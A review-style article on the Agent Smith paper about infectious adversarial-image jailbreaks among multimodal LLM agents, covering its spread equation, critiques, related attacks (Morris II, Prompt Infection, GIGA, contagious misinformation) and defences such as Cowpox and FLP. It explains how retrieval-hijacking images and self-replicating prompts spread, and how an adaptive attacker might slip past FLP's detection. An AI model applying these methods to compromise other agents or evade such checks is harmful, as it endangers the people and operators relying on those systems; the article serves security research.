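# Reception and influence of the Agent Smith paper on multi-agent AI security

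## What the Agent Smith paper showed and what it assumed

Agent Smith is an attack on groups of AI agents, and the short name of the 2024 research paper that describes it. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses what to do next, usually with a memory of past events and sometimes with tools such as a web browser. Multimodal agents use models that accept images as well as text. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is an input that defeats this training. Some jailbreaks are adversarial images, which are pictures altered slightly to make a model react in a way the attacker chose.

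Earlier work on adversarial images had dealt mostly with single models. In *Agent Smith*, Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) studied agents that talk to one another and remember what they see. They placed an adversarial image in one simulated agent's memory and found that it spread through conversation alone to almost all the others, which then produced harmful output too. They called this an infectious jailbreak because the attacker acts only once and the image passes from agent to agent on its own.

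Xiangming Gu, Xiaosen Zheng and Tianyu Pang contributed equally to *Agent Smith* and rolled dice to decide the order of their names. Pang led the project at Sea AI Lab, the research lab of the Singapore internet company Sea. Gu, from the National University of Singapore, and Zheng, from Singapore Management University, were interns there. The group posted the paper online on 13 February 2024 and published it that summer at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main venues. The title refers to the character in the *Matrix* films who turns other people into copies of himself, and the group's conference slides open with him.

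### One chat round

Each simulated agent has a name, a role to play (such as a snooty frog who likes nature), a short record of recent conversations and an image album. The album normally holds ten pictures. Once it is full, each new picture replaces the oldest one.

In each chat round, the simulation randomly splits the agents into questioners and answerers and pairs them off. The questioner writes a brief plan for the conversation, and its retrieval module searches its album for the picture that best matches the plan. The questioner then writes a question about the picture and sends both to its partner, which replies. Both agents keep the text of the exchange, but only the answerer adds the picture to its album.

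Agents also pass ordinary pictures to each other in this way, but the adversarial image differs in two respects. The retrieval module picks it almost regardless of the plan, and the model responds to it with a harmful sentence that the attacker chose beforehand. An agent carrying the image therefore tends to pass it on whenever it is the questioner. The answerer stores the image and can pass it on in a later round. The image spreads only from questioner to answerer, a restriction that Gu and colleagues chose to make the attack harder.

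### The spread equation

The mathematics comes from the study of infectious disease. Let c be the share of agents that carry the image. The transmission rate β is the chance that a questioner with the image passes it to a partner without it. The recovery rate γ is the chance that an agent with the image loses it in a given round.

A new infection needs a questioner with the image and an answerer without it. With random pairing, the chance of such a pair is c(1−c), and the chance that the image also crosses over is βc(1−c). There is one pair for every two agents, so new infections raise the carrying share by half that amount per round, while recoveries lower it by γc:

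dc/dt = βc(1−c)/2 − γc

When few agents carry the image, 1−c is close to one and the infection grows exponentially. Growth slows as more questioners meet partners that already have the image, and it stops when the share of agents carrying it reaches 1 − 2γ/β. If β is at most 2γ, the two terms do not balance at any positive share, and the share falls to zero from any starting point.

If β is 0.8 and γ is 0.1, the long-run share is 1 − 0.2/0.8, or 75%, whether the attacker starts with one agent or with nearly all of them. If γ is 0.4 instead, the long-run share is zero, but the decline is slow because this case is exactly on the boundary. Under the equation, if half the agents carry the image at the start, about 2.4% still carry it after 100 rounds. A defence that only just met the condition would therefore take a long time to clear the infection.

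An agent that carries the image may not misbehave in every round. Gu and colleagues use a third quantity, α, for the chance that it produces the harmful output in a given round. If α is 0.95 and 75% of agents carry the image, about 71% of all agents misbehave.

The equation also accounts for the phrase "exponentially fast" in the paper's title. With β = 1 and γ = 0, the number of carriers initially grows by a factor of about 1.65 per round, and so by a factor of roughly a thousand in 14 rounds (2 × ln 1000 ≈ 13.8). Infecting a billion agents from a single carrier would therefore take only about 14 more rounds than infecting a million.

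This analysis treats β and γ as constants, although Gu and colleagues acknowledge that both can change from round to round in practice. When they simulated the process numerically with fixed rates and 16,384 agents, the curves matched the theory. This confirms the derivation but provides little evidence about the rates real agents would have.

### Results with 256 agents

Agent Smith measured those rates in conditions closer to practice by running agents on actual models. Most experiments used 256 agents built on LLaVA-1.5, an open model with seven billion parameters, and began with the image in one agent's album. An agent counted as infected only if it produced the chosen harmful sentence word for word. These target sentences came from a standard test set, excluding those that already drew harmful responses from the model without an attack.

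In the default setting, where agents hold fairly long and varied conversations, 17–21% of them had misbehaved at least once by round 8, 88–92% by round 16, and more than 99% by round 24. The current infection ratio, which counts only agents misbehaving in a given round, was about 98% by then.

Simpler attacks did far worse. The group tried a text message urging agents to repeat and spread harmful content, and also a picture with written instructions on it. Neither infected a single agent. Jailbreaking one agent per round by conventional means would reach at most 32 of the 256 in 32 rounds. So the ability to talk was not enough to make these agents infectious; the attack needed an image that also controlled retrieval. (Later researchers did get text to spread between agents, using other methods and settings.)

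The result held on a larger version of LLaVA-1.5 and on InstructBLIP, another open model. It also held in a population that was half LLaVA and half InstructBLIP, where almost all agents of both kinds were misbehaving by the end. The attacker had prepared the image against both models, so this experiment shows that one image can work on two known models, but not that it would work on an unknown one. In a further test, nearly all agents produced a harmful command for a software tool before round 24, although the tool was a harmless placeholder.

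The infection spread more slowly when albums were smaller. At round 16, the current infection ratio was 44–56% when albums held two pictures and 78–90% when they held ten. This is because an agent receives a picture only when it answers, roughly every second round, so a copy of the image lasts about four rounds in an album of two and about 20 in an album of ten. The small-album runs still reached 90% by about round 23, probably because once most agents carry the image, many of the pictures entering an album are copies of it, so fewer agents recover than a constant γ would suggest.

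The attack failed in some runs, mainly when Gu and colleagues allowed only very small alterations to the picture. In one such run the infection grew very slowly, in another it collapsed suddenly, and in a third it never took off. In all three, agents kept retrieving the picture and passing it on (β stayed high), but it no longer reliably triggered the target sentence (α fell). The group attributes this to conversations drifting away from those for which they had prepared the image.

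Many of the outputs counted as failures were still harmful. They were near-copies of the target, with a word changed or an irrelevant sentence added. Gu and colleagues therefore argue that exact matching understates how well the attack works, and they are right about the examples they give.

### The million-agent run

The paper became known for simulating one million agents (1,048,576 in its largest run). Running 32 chat rounds at that scale took eight high-end graphics processors nearly a month. To save computation, Gu and colleagues started with the image in the albums of 1,024 agents instead of one. By round 22, 96% of the agents were misbehaving.

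The paper states this in its main text and again in an appendix. But the caption of its opening figure describes an attacker who feeds the image to one randomly selected agent out of a million and reaches nearly 100% infection after 27 to 31 rounds. Gu and colleagues repeated that description in a summary on the laboratory's website, without mentioning the 1,024. The title is accurate, since there was a single image, but a reader who stops at the caption will get the starting conditions wrong.

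Under the paper's equation with β = 1 and γ = 0, growing from one carrier to 1,024 takes 2 × ln 1024, or about 14 rounds, which would raise the caption's 27 to 31 rounds to roughly 41 to 45. This estimate slightly favors the attacker because the equation treats time as continuous. Counted round by round, the number of carriers can multiply by at most 1.5 per round, since only half of them are questioners, so reaching 1,024 takes about 17 rounds. With β = 0.8 and γ = 0.1, the equation gives 23 rounds.

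The shortcut therefore affects the speed of the attack much more than its outcome. A lone carrier could lose the image before passing it on, which an equation for large populations does not account for, but the attack still took off in the 256-agent runs, which started from one carrier. The million-agent run adds only modest evidence to those runs. The equation uses the starting share of carriers, not the population size, and smaller populations with the same starting share followed almost the same course, reaching 95% at round 22 with 16,384 agents and 96% with 131,072. The large run also tested only one harmful sentence, while the standard experiments averaged over five.

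### What the result depends on

Critics have since focused on the simulated environment. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreaks against agents, lists assumptions that existing multi-agent attacks rely on, "limiting their generality." These include explicit memory retrieval and randomized interactions, which are both central to Agent Smith.

Random pairing means that any agent may meet any other in any round, with no departments or gatekeepers between them. Most organisations would not connect their agents like that. In *A Troublemaker with Contagious Jailbreak Makes Chaos in Honest Towns*, Men, Cao and colleagues (2024) measured how network shape affects a text-based attack that spreads false information among 20 agents. The attack's peak success rate was 91% when every agent could talk to every other, 44% when the agents stood in a line and 39% when they all communicated through a central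 one. Their attack differs too much from Agent Smith for these numbers to apply to it, but less connected networks should lower Agent Smith's success rate too.

The simulation also passes images on unchanged. Text rarely survives intact because agents reword what they hear, and Men and colleagues found that ordinary poisoned text stopped influencing retrieval within about three retellings. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) write in *Mind Viruses* that in attacks of the Agent Smith type "the architecture does the copying". No agent has to be persuaded to pass anything along. Gu and colleagues did test random resizing, mirroring and compression of the image in transit. The infection still spread, with fluctuations once it had reached about 90%, but they had prepared the image for these changes and had allowed themselves larger alterations when making it.

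The attacker also needs access to the inner workings of both the agents' model and the retrieval module, and a sample of conversations from similar agents. *Cowpox* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which reused the simulation to test a defence, says an attacker could have this access in an open system that lets outsiders join with their own agent. It adds that running every agent on the same model, as it did, makes the population more vulnerable. The mixed run with LLaVA and InstructBLIP suggests that mixing models gives little protection on its own if the attacker knows all of them. Keeping the models secret might protect better, but the experiments did not test this.

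Finally, the models were small, open ones from 2023. Because they were open, the attacker had full knowledge of them. The paper tested no leading commercial model, so it is unclear whether a stronger model would repeat a harmful sentence as readily, or would detect that a picture of a household object had led to a threat.

Gu and colleagues did not claim to have broken a deployed system. They call random pairwise chat a "proof-of-concept instantiation" of how agents interact, but say it offers insights for more realistic cases, such as agents that operate a computer by reading screenshots. They mainly call for a practical defence, which they describe as "an open and urgent question". Designers can aim for the condition β ≤ 2γ by making the image harder to retrieve, which lowers β, or by clearing it from memory sooner, which raises γ. The condition does not specify how to do either, and later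 defences have tried to meet it in different ways. Agent Smith names a few candidates, including cleaning images before use and training models on adversarial examples, and warns that attackers could adapt to these as well.

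## How the press, risk reports and later attack studies used the result

A few writers outside machine learning mentioned *Agent Smith* within weeks. On 18 February 2024, five days after Gu and colleagues posted the paper, a personal blog linked to it and quoted its summary without comment. *As AI agents spread, so do the risks, scholars say* (2024), a press article that Hi-Network reposted on 4 March, gave a fuller account. Its author called the work a "theoretical paper" and explained that the researchers had simulated the agents. That label understates the experiments, which ran on actual models, but it gave readers a fairer idea of the evidence than the paper's title does.

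The article is less reliable on how the attack works. The image works without any harmful text in the agents' chat histories, but the author writes that the researchers put such text there and that the image then led an agent to retrieve it. A reader might wrongly conclude that screening chat logs would prevent an outbreak.

In the newsletter item *MS Copilot's analysis of the paper "Agent Smith"*, Pascal asked Microsoft's chatbot about the paper. The chatbot compared the attack to a computer virus and mentioned that the million agents were simulated. These items show that the paper reached some non-specialists, but they are too few to show wide coverage. Interest in the code was also moderate. By mid-May 2026, the *Agent Smith* repository had 117 stars on GitHub, where users star projects they like or want to find again. Its last recorded activity was in March 2024, about six weeks after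 the paper came out.

Promptfoo, which makes software for testing AI applications, also lists the attack in its public catalogue of model vulnerabilities. Its entry, *Infectious Multi-Agent Jailbreak*, describes the impact as near-total compromise of a multi-agent system, with possible dangerous actions if the agents control robots. Gu and colleagues did not test such actions; their closest experiment used a placeholder software tool. The entry has an internal number rather than one from CVE, the standard public list of software flaws. Promptfoo gives it no severity rating and notes that independent reproduction "is not documented", although Wu and colleagues later ran the attack again to test their Cowpox defence.

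The catalogue is also imprecise about which models the attack affects. It lists GPT-4V, an OpenAI model, among those the paper evaluated, and another version of the entry from Promptfoo adds Llama 2. The infection experiments used only LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP. A company checking the catalogue for risks to its own agents could therefore think the attack had worked on a leading commercial model.

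Promptfoo gives sounder advice, most of which fits the spread equation. It recommends limiting how often agents exchange images, regularly purging their memories, and having a way to restore infected agents that still works when many are infected at once.

### A place in the literature on multi-agent risk

A year after the Agent Smith paper, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) used the result more carefully. It surveys what could go wrong when many AI agents interact. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation between AI systems, published the survey, and its 44 authors include researchers from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and several universities.

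In their survey, Hammond and colleagues cite Agent Smith as evidence that some network structures let errors spread between agents when an attacker introduces them on purpose. They also cite it among "preliminary evidence" that attacks similar to computer worms, which are programs that copy themselves across networks, can work on groups of agents. They cite it again when they recommend that developers test agents for weaknesses that spread through interaction. As far as Hammond and colleagues knew, security tests of leading models at the time covered only individual systems.

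"Preliminary" is a fair word for the evidence, but the survey's longer description of the attack is less careful. It says that one image can compromise an entire network of up to a million agents in a logarithmic number of steps. It does not mention that the agents were simulated, that they met at random, or that the attacker needed access to the inner workings of their model.

The assumption that agents meet at random matters most for the claim about speed. Under the paper's equation, an early infection grows at a rate of (β − 2γ)/2 per round. If β is 0.8 and γ is 0.1, the number of carriers grows tenfold in about eight rounds. If β is 0.3 instead, that takes about 46 rounds, which would give operators far more time to react. In both cases, the time needed to spread grows with the logarithm of the number of agents. That is no longer true if agents can talk only to their neighbours on a line.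 An image that started in the middle of a line of a million agents could reach at most two new agents per round, so it would need about 500,000 rounds to reach everyone.

Elsewhere in the survey, Hammond and colleagues call for simulations that match real deployments closely enough to predict them, which would settle how far such results apply. They acknowledge that groups of advanced agents were still rare when they wrote. They also warn that many agents will probably run on a few similar models and share the same weaknesses. That makes Agent Smith's assumption that agents share a common model more realistic than its assumption that they pair at random.

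### An email worm from the same season

Within weeks of the Agent Smith paper, Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi published a worm aimed at applications people were starting to use. They called it Morris II, after the Morris worm that disrupted the internet in 1988. According to TechRadar's *Researchers create AI "worms" able to spread between systems*, Cohen was at the Israel Institute of Technology, Bitton at the software company Intuit and Nassi at Cornell Tech.

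Morris II relies on a self-replicating prompt, a malicious instruction that also makes the model repeat it in its output. The main demonstration used AI assistants that read and answer email. If an assistant includes the malicious text in a reply, the recipient's assistant may read it and do the same. IBM's *Researchers develop malicious AI 'worm' targeting generative AI systems* lists the models tested as ChatGPT, Gemini and LLaVA, so the tests, unlike Agent Smith's, included leading commercial systems of the time.

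Agent Smith measured how an infection grows in a population of agents and gave a condition under which it dies out. Morris II showed a plausible way for a worm to spread between different people's applications, without anyone having to connect a large population of agents. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi built the Morris II worm as a demonstration and had not found it in the wild, although TechRadar wrote that it "wriggles through the web".

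Security Boulevard's *Self-Replicating AI Malware is Here* (2024) quoted Cohen and colleagues' claim that their worm, Morris II, was "the first malware (worm) that exploits GenAI [generative AI] services to spread malware". Gu and colleagues had posted Agent Smith earlier, but they claimed a new form of jailbreak, not a worm for existing services, so both groups could reasonably claim a first. Later writers have not credited the two papers equally. For example, Hammond and colleagues cite Agent Smith and two later studies, but not Morris II, when they compare agent attacks to computer worms.

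### Prompt Infection

One later study, by Lee and Tiwari (2024) of University College London and Stanford, moved the idea from images to text. In their attack, called Prompt Infection, a malicious prompt gets each agent to carry out a task and pass the prompt on. They tested it on OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-3.5.

Lee and Tiwari first studied a pipeline, in which agents with different jobs work on a request in turn. One might read a web page or document, and the next might process what it found. The attacker hides the prompt in the page or document and never contacts the later agents. Lee and Tiwari considered harms including data theft, scams and misinformation.

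In some pipelines every agent could see all the messages, so the malicious prompt could reach everyone without any agent repeating it. In others, each agent saw only what the agents before it passed on, and the prompt went no further than the first agent unless that agent included it in its output. Lee and Tiwari found that the systems were highly vulnerable even without full sharing. Hiding messages from most agents is therefore not a sufficient defence.

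A pipeline is also easier to attack than Agent Smith's simulation, because each agent's output goes directly into the next agent's input and the prompt does not have to compete with other memories for attention. This may help explain why text spread here while Gu and colleagues' text messages infected no agents, though the models were also quite different.

Lee and Tiwari's second setting was closer to Agent Smith. They simulated a town of 10 to 50 agents that talked to one another and stored memories of what they heard. A language model scored each memory for importance, and the score affected whether an agent recalled it later. The infection died out unless the malicious prompt also manipulated its own score.

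This is some of the best support for Agent Smith's account of why infections spread, because it comes from another team using text and different models. In both simulations, the attack had to control what agents retrieved from memory. Memory scoring is therefore a security concern for designers, and a system has an obvious weakness if incoming text can influence its own importance score.

Lee and Tiwari report that GPT-4o ignored the malicious prompt in 66% of cases with self-replicating attacks, compared with 9% for GPT-3.5. These figures come from a breakdown of why attacks failed, so they may describe only the failures. In that case, if half of all attacks on GPT-4o had failed, for example, it would have ignored the prompt in only a third of all attacks. Both models are also several generations old, so the figures are weak evidence of how often current models would ignore such prompts.

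Lee and Tiwari proposed a defence called LLM (large language model) Tagging, which labels each agent's message to show that it came from another agent, not the user. The label is meant to make a model less likely to follow instructions from another agent than from the user. But honest messages between agents carry the same label, and agents in a pipeline often have to act on them, so the label cannot distinguish legitimate requests from malicious ones. Lee and Tiwari claim a significant reduction in spread for tagging combined with existing safeguards, not for tagging alone. Tagging would probably do little against Agent Smith, because its image does not depend on the model mistaking another agent's words for the user's.

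### Does Agent Smith replicate itself?

Lee and Tiwari distinguish their attack, Prompt Infection, from earlier work by writing that Agent Smith "does not incorporate self-replication". They are right if self-replication requires the model itself to do the copying. The compromised model in Prompt Infection writes out the malicious prompt again, whereas the model in Agent Smith never produces a new version of the image, which retrieval and memory copy as they would any ordinary picture.

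The statement is correct if self-replication means that the model itself reproduces the attack, but it misleads readers who take it to mean that Agent Smith's image does not multiply. The image replicates as a biological virus does, by relying on its host's machinery. Without this replication, the exponential growth in the experiments would have been impossible.

The disagreement matters when choosing a defense. Preventing agents from forwarding images would stop Agent Smith completely but would not affect text attacks. Training a model to refuse to repeat suspicious instructions could stop Prompt Infection, but an agent could still pass on an image without an instruction from its model.

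Copying through the model is also less dependable. If r is the chance that an agent retrieves the malicious item and k is the chance that its partner then receives a working copy, the transmission rate in a randomly mixing population is r × k. For Agent Smith, k is essentially one because the file arrives unchanged. For text that a model has to write out, k may be much lower. With r at 0.8 and a forgetting rate γ of 0.1, the infection persists only if k is above 0.25. If agents forget twice as fast, k must be above 0.5.

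In a small experiment, Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles. After each rewrite, they tested whether the model could still answer ten factual questions about each article. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. A self-replicating prompt should fare better than a news article because it includes an instruction to preserve the text. Still, the result shows why an attacker cannot assume that text will survive a chain of agents by default.

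### Two attempts to make text spread

Tianyu Pang, Chao Du and Min Lin, who had worked on Agent Smith, took up this problem with three other researchers. *Infecting LLM Agents via Generalizable Adversarial Attack* (Yu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) presented a text attack at a workshop of NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. In the abstract, they claim to "initiate the study" of such vulnerabilities among agents that exchange messages over many rounds. This is odd given the shared authorship, and makes sense only if the claim refers to text agents working on a shared task.

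Yu and colleagues study when a malicious string of text given to one agent can eventually compromise every agent in the group. They conclude that agents must be very likely to repeat the string whatever else is in their memories. Existing attacks often don't meet this condition, because a string that works in one conversation may not work in the next. Their method, the Generalizable Infectious Gradient Attack (GIGA), searches for strings that keep working as the context changes. They report that the attack spread across large collections of models and got past a defence that rewrites incoming prompts to break up malicious strings.

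This requirement gives text attacks a weakness that Agent Smith lacks. In the failed Agent Smith runs, agents still passed the image on after it had stopped triggering the harmful sentence. With text, a change of context can stop the copying as well as the harmful output, because the model has to generate both. Researchers developed GIGA to try to remove this weakness, and their need for a new method suggests that earlier text attacks did not easily become infectious.

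Men and colleagues reached a similar diagnosis with a different design. Many earlier attacks assumed that agents share one memory, so poisoning it once affects every agent. Men and colleagues instead simulated a town where each agent has its own memory, as in Agent Smith, and a single attacker tries to mislead the whole group. Poisoned text loses its effect as agents pass it along, which they call "toxicity disappearing". One part of their attack text makes agents more likely to retrieve it and another makes them copy it, which correspond to r and k above.

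The attack outperformed the comparison methods by about 24% when agents were connected in a line and 19% when all communication went through a central agent. The gain was largest, about 53%, in a group of 100 agents. This makes sense if text degrades as agents pass it on, since large groups give it more chances to degrade. But even the improved attack never reached half of the agents in the line or the hub, so better copying did not cancel out the protection that a sparse network gives. The study counted agents that gave false information, not agents that broke safety rules, and a model may repeat a plausible falsehood more readily than a threat.

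Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues also saw malicious instructions pass through several agents in turn, this time among agents working on a shared objective. They began with one compromised agent and tried several ways to protect the others. Two of these were "vaccines" that worked through an agent's memory, as the attacks did, by giving it false memories of having handled malicious input safely.

In August 2026 He Chenyang, a master's student at the Beijing Institute of Technology, gave a seminar on Agent Smith titled *面向多智能体的传染性越狱* ("Infectious jailbreaks of multi-agent systems"). In the slides, He Chenyang credits Gu and colleagues with the first infectious jailbreak and places Prompt Infection after it in the same line of work. He Chenyang also concludes that the test environment was too idealised and that the attack depends heavily on how the system is built. The suggestions for future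 work are more realistic groups of agents, stronger models, and attacks that travel through documents, web pages and tool output.

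## Defences tested in the Agent Smith simulation

*Agent Smith* left open how to build a practical defence that meets its die-out condition, β ≤ 2γ. Two teams have since tested defences against the attack in the same simulation. Cowpox has a few agents make a harmless image that spreads through the population as the attack does. Foresight-Guided Local Purification (FLP) has every agent check itself for signs of infection and delete suspicious images.

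### How Cowpox works

Cowpox shares its name with the mild disease that protects people against smallpox. Wu and colleagues designed it for systems with too many agents to protect individually, most of them outside the defender's control, such as agents on other people's phones. It therefore runs on only a few agents, which otherwise chat as normal.

A Cowpox agent uses a language model to check whether its latest answer looks harmful. If the model flags the answer, the agent makes a cure image, either by altering the suspicious image until it stops triggering harmful output or by altering a harmless image it has seen. The agent adjusts the cure until the retrieval module ranks it slightly above the adversarial image whenever the recent chat contains the harmful sentence. The cure then replaces the adversarial image in the agent's album.

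An infected agent that receives the cure image may still have the adversarial image in its album, but it tends to retrieve the cure and pass that on instead. An uninfected agent that receives the cure is immune for as long as the cure stays in its album.

Wu and colleagues' condition for recovery compares two rates. Let ε be the chance that a questioner with the cure converts an infected partner, and η the chance that an infected questioner converts a cured one. The infection dies out if ε is greater than η. To see why, let q be the share of agents with the cure and c the share with the infection. If agents never lose pictures, and the cure converts infected and uninfected agents equally easily, then

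dq/dt = q[ε(1−q) − ηc]/2

Infected agents can make up at most 1−q of the population, so if ε exceeds η, the bracketed expression is positive and the cured share grows until it reaches 100%.

The condition guarantees recovery, but recovery can be slow. If one agent in 128 has the cure and all the others are infected, the cure takes about 14 rounds to reach half the population when ε is 0.8 and η is 0.1, but about 97 rounds when ε is 0.5 and η is 0.4.

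### Recovery after most agents have misbehaved

Wu and colleagues tested Cowpox on 128 agents running LLaVA-1.5, four of which were defenders. At round 50 the current infection ratio was 0–3%, compared with 94–99% without the defence. But the ratio had peaked at 55–78%, and by round 32 between 84% and 92% of agents had misbehaved at least once. Wu and colleagues estimate that the defenders spared nearly 10% of agents from infection. Cowpox is therefore mainly a way to recover from an outbreak, and it helps little if a single harmful action does lasting damage.

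The delay occurs because there are so few defenders. The image spreads through the agents in a roughly random order, so with four defenders among 128 agents, it infects an average of about 26 others before it reaches one. The cure then starts from a single agent while the outbreak is already growing exponentially. With 16 defenders, the image would infect only seven or eight agents first, and in Wu and colleagues' runs the peak fell to nearly 40%. When they kept four defenders but raised the population to 512, the peak came later and was higher.

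Some of the published figures contain errors. In two of the four attack settings, the results without Cowpox are almost identical, and in both, the current ratio at round 16 (61%) is higher than the cumulative ratio (44%), which is impossible because an agent that is misbehaving now has misbehaved at least once. The main finding holds without those two settings, since in the other two, 97–99% of undefended agents were misbehaving at round 50.

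The detector is fairly weak. Wu and colleagues used LLaVA itself as the detector and report 84.7% accuracy, 2.8% false positives and 12.5% false negatives from a single check. When they checked each output three times and flagged it if any check was positive, the figures were 89.1%, 7.9% and 3.0%. Each set sums to 100%, so the error figures are apparently shares of all outputs tested. If half of those outputs were harmful, a single check would have missed 25% of the harmful ones.

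Wu and colleagues argue that Cowpox can tolerate such errors because few agents run the detector, so false alarms affect few pictures, and a defender that misses the adversarial image will usually encounter it again. Another encounter helps less if the detector consistently fails to recognise a particular harmful sentence. The detector would probably also struggle with plausible falsehoods like those in Men and colleagues' attack, which do not look harmful.

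With smaller albums, infections under Cowpox peaked at a lower level, but more agents became infected over the whole run because agents lost the cure as well as the adversarial image and became vulnerable again. Promptfoo's advice to purge agents' memories regularly could therefore weaken this defence.

Cowpox also worked when Wu and colleagues released ten adversarial images at once, and when they mixed two models and two retrieval systems in the agent population. The attack was less effective in the mixed population, while the cure worked almost as well as before. A cure only has to be retrieved ahead of other images, whereas an adversarial image must also make each model produce the harmful sentence.

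The same asymmetry helps against an attacker who adapts. Wu and colleagues let an attacker obtain the cure image and use it to build a new adversarial image that would outrank it. The new image, released at round 65, caused a second outbreak with a much lower peak than the first. They also argue that for any adversarial image there is a cure that ranks at least as high. But a defender still has to find and counter each new image. The test covered only one such release, and the attack targeted retrieval, so the result shows little about an attacker who tries to fool the detector.

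Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested both attack and defence in "a single experimental environment". They expect Cowpox to work in many other systems where the attack works, because it spreads by almost the same mechanism. That is plausible, but the defender would still need detailed knowledge of the retrieval system to make a cure that outranks the attack.

### Does a shared cure make agents repetitive?

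Under the equation for Cowpox, every agent ends up carrying the cure. Ma, Yang and Zhang (2026) object to this outcome in *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads*. They argue that if all agents prefer the same picture, their conversations become alike, and the defence has suppressed the infection without restoring the agents to normal. Wu and colleagues had conceded part of this. They found that Cowpox agents tend to choose only one or two cures, which may lead to "monotonous conversation topics", and suggested that defenders send out cures based on varied pictures.

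Ma and colleagues ran Cowpox themselves and compared the variety of pictures agents retrieved with that in an unattacked population. Over 64 rounds, agents with Cowpox showed 41–60% of the normal variety, and undefended agents showed 27–29%. These figures include the rounds when the infection peaked, so part of the loss came from the infection rather than the cure.

One run helps separate the two causes. Cowpox had cut the current infection ratio to 7% by round 24, yet cumulative variety fell from 53% at round 32 to 42% at round 64. If normal variety was steady, agents showed only about 32% of it in the second half of the run. The cure therefore seems to have made the pictures much more repetitive.

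The objection to Cowpox is right about the pictures, but it overstates how alike the agents' conversations became. On average, the conversations differed from one another about as much as in the population without an attack, though they drifted towards other subjects, and further than under Ma and colleagues' own defence. Cowpox agents were also still useful. When Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o score their answers to ordinary requests, the scores fell during the attack and then recovered.

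### Foresight-Guided Local Purification

In FLP, each agent examines itself before it talks to anyone, so no shared cure is needed. The agent takes on several invented personas, four by default, and simulates conversations between them using its own album. The personas would normally choose different pictures and discuss different things, but if the album contains an adversarial image, they tend to choose it and produce similar harmful text.

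The defence uses entropy to measure the variety of retrieved pictures. Entropy is higher when choices are more evenly spread. Four simulated chats that retrieve four different pictures have an entropy of two bits. If three of them retrieve the same picture, the entropy is about 0.8 bits, and if all four do, it is zero. A similar score measures the variety of the text. FLP treats an agent as infected only if both scores fall below thresholds taken from clean populations.

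FLP then looks for the image. If the agent's simulated conversations have changed sharply since the previous check, the infection is probably recent, and FLP deletes the newest picture and chat record. Otherwise it splits the album in half, tests each half, and keeps dividing any half that looks infected. Once a suspicious group contains three pictures or fewer, FLP deletes the whole group.

FLP therefore deletes harmless pictures too. In an album of ten, the final group has two or three pictures, so deleting one adversarial image usually removes one or two others with it. In a test on 1,000 agents, most of them infected, FLP removed 97.7% of the adversarial images and 19.4% of the harmless ones.

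Ma and colleagues then ran the full simulation with 128 agents, four of which were infected at the start. Without a defence, every agent misbehaved at some point. With Cowpox at least 94.5% did, and with FLP at most 5.47%, or seven agents. In most settings no agent misbehaved with FLP, because it had deleted all the planted images before the first conversation.

The comparison is fair on prevention but less fair on recovery. Ma and colleagues' main results table gives the current infection ratio only up to round 24, but in Wu and colleagues' runs, Cowpox took until rounds 35 to 40 to reduce the ratio to 10%. Ma and colleagues do say in their text that infections under Cowpox later fell to zero.

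FLP also kept the infection ratio at zero on three other models, InternVL2, InstructBLIP and Qwen2-VL. The comparison figures for InternVL2 and InstructBLIP are identical to two decimal places, both with Cowpox and with no defence, so at least one set is probably a mistake. With FLP on InternVL2, no agents misbehaved, but they showed only 54% of the normal variety of pictures over 64 rounds. Cowpox did worse, at 18%, but FLP's result still weakens the claim that deleting images leaves agents unchanged.

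#### False alarms and computing cost

In a separate test on 800 agents, FLP detected 88–100% of infected agents and wrongly flagged about 6–7% of healthy ones. Ma and colleagues say that 70% of the 800 agents carried an adversarial image, but their accuracy and precision figures fit a share of 30%. The discrepancy matters little for the detection rates, but false alarms matter more when infections are rare. At a rate of 6%, a healthy population of 128 agents would produce about eight false alarms each time all the agents ran the check.

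FLP takes twice as long with its default four personas as with one, and four times as long with eight. These figures do not include a comparison with running no defence, where the increase is probably much larger. A real conversation takes three calls to the model (for the plan, the question and the answer), or one and a half per agent. Four personas form two pairs, so even one simulated exchange per pair adds six calls per agent. By this rough count, FLP would multiply the number of model calls by at least five. Ma and colleagues suggest running the checks while agents are idle, which would reduce delays but not total computing.

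#### No test against an adaptive attacker

Ma and colleagues did not test FLP against an attacker who knows how it works. They argue that such an attacker would face a conflict, because an infectious image has to produce the repetitive behaviour that FLP checks for.

An attacker may be able to work around this conflict, because an image can spread without completely dominating retrieval. With a transmission rate of 0.5 and a recovery rate of 0.1, the spread equation predicts that 60% of undefended agents will eventually carry the image. FLP would detect it only if the variety scores for both pictures and text fell below their thresholds, so an attacker would need to keep only one score above its threshold to avoid detection. Until someone tests an attack designed to evade FLP, the near-zero infection ratios apply only to attacks designed without FLP in mind.

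### Who has to install the defence

FLP caught 88% of infected agents and removed 97.7% of the images. If those rates held in every chat round, the recovery rate would be about 0.86. A rate of 0.5 is enough for the infection to die out, even when every questioner with the image passes it on.

But that assumes every agent runs FLP. With β at 0.8 and γ at 0.1, an unprotected carrier passes the image to about four others before losing it, while few agents are infected. At least three quarters of the population would then need protection to stop an outbreak, even if protected agents never passed the image on. FLP therefore suits a company that runs all its own agents. In an open network where outsiders bring their own, a defender may be unable to protect that many, and Cowpox has the advantage because it can help agents that the defender does not control.

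The two defences also need different kinds of access. Cowpox needs full access to a few agents, including the internals of their retrieval module, but none to the rest. FLP needs to read and delete the memories of every agent it protects and run simulated chats on their models, but it does not need to know the models' internals. An operator who controls every agent and has enough computing power has good reason to prefer FLP, since it usually stopped the outbreak before any agent misbehaved.

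### Evidence from other systems

The remaining evidence comes from outside the simulation. *Poisoned-MRAG* (2025) tested image purification, a defence Gu and colleagues had suggested, in a system that answers questions by retrieving pictures and text. Purification cut the success rate of an attack based on altered images by about 65 percentage points, but it also lowered the system's accuracy from 82% to 70% when there was no attack. Purifying about 335,000 images took about 23 hours on four high-end graphics processors, or roughly one processor-second per image. That much computation would probably be practical for agents that exchange one picture per conversation, so the loss of accuracy looks like the bigger obstacle.

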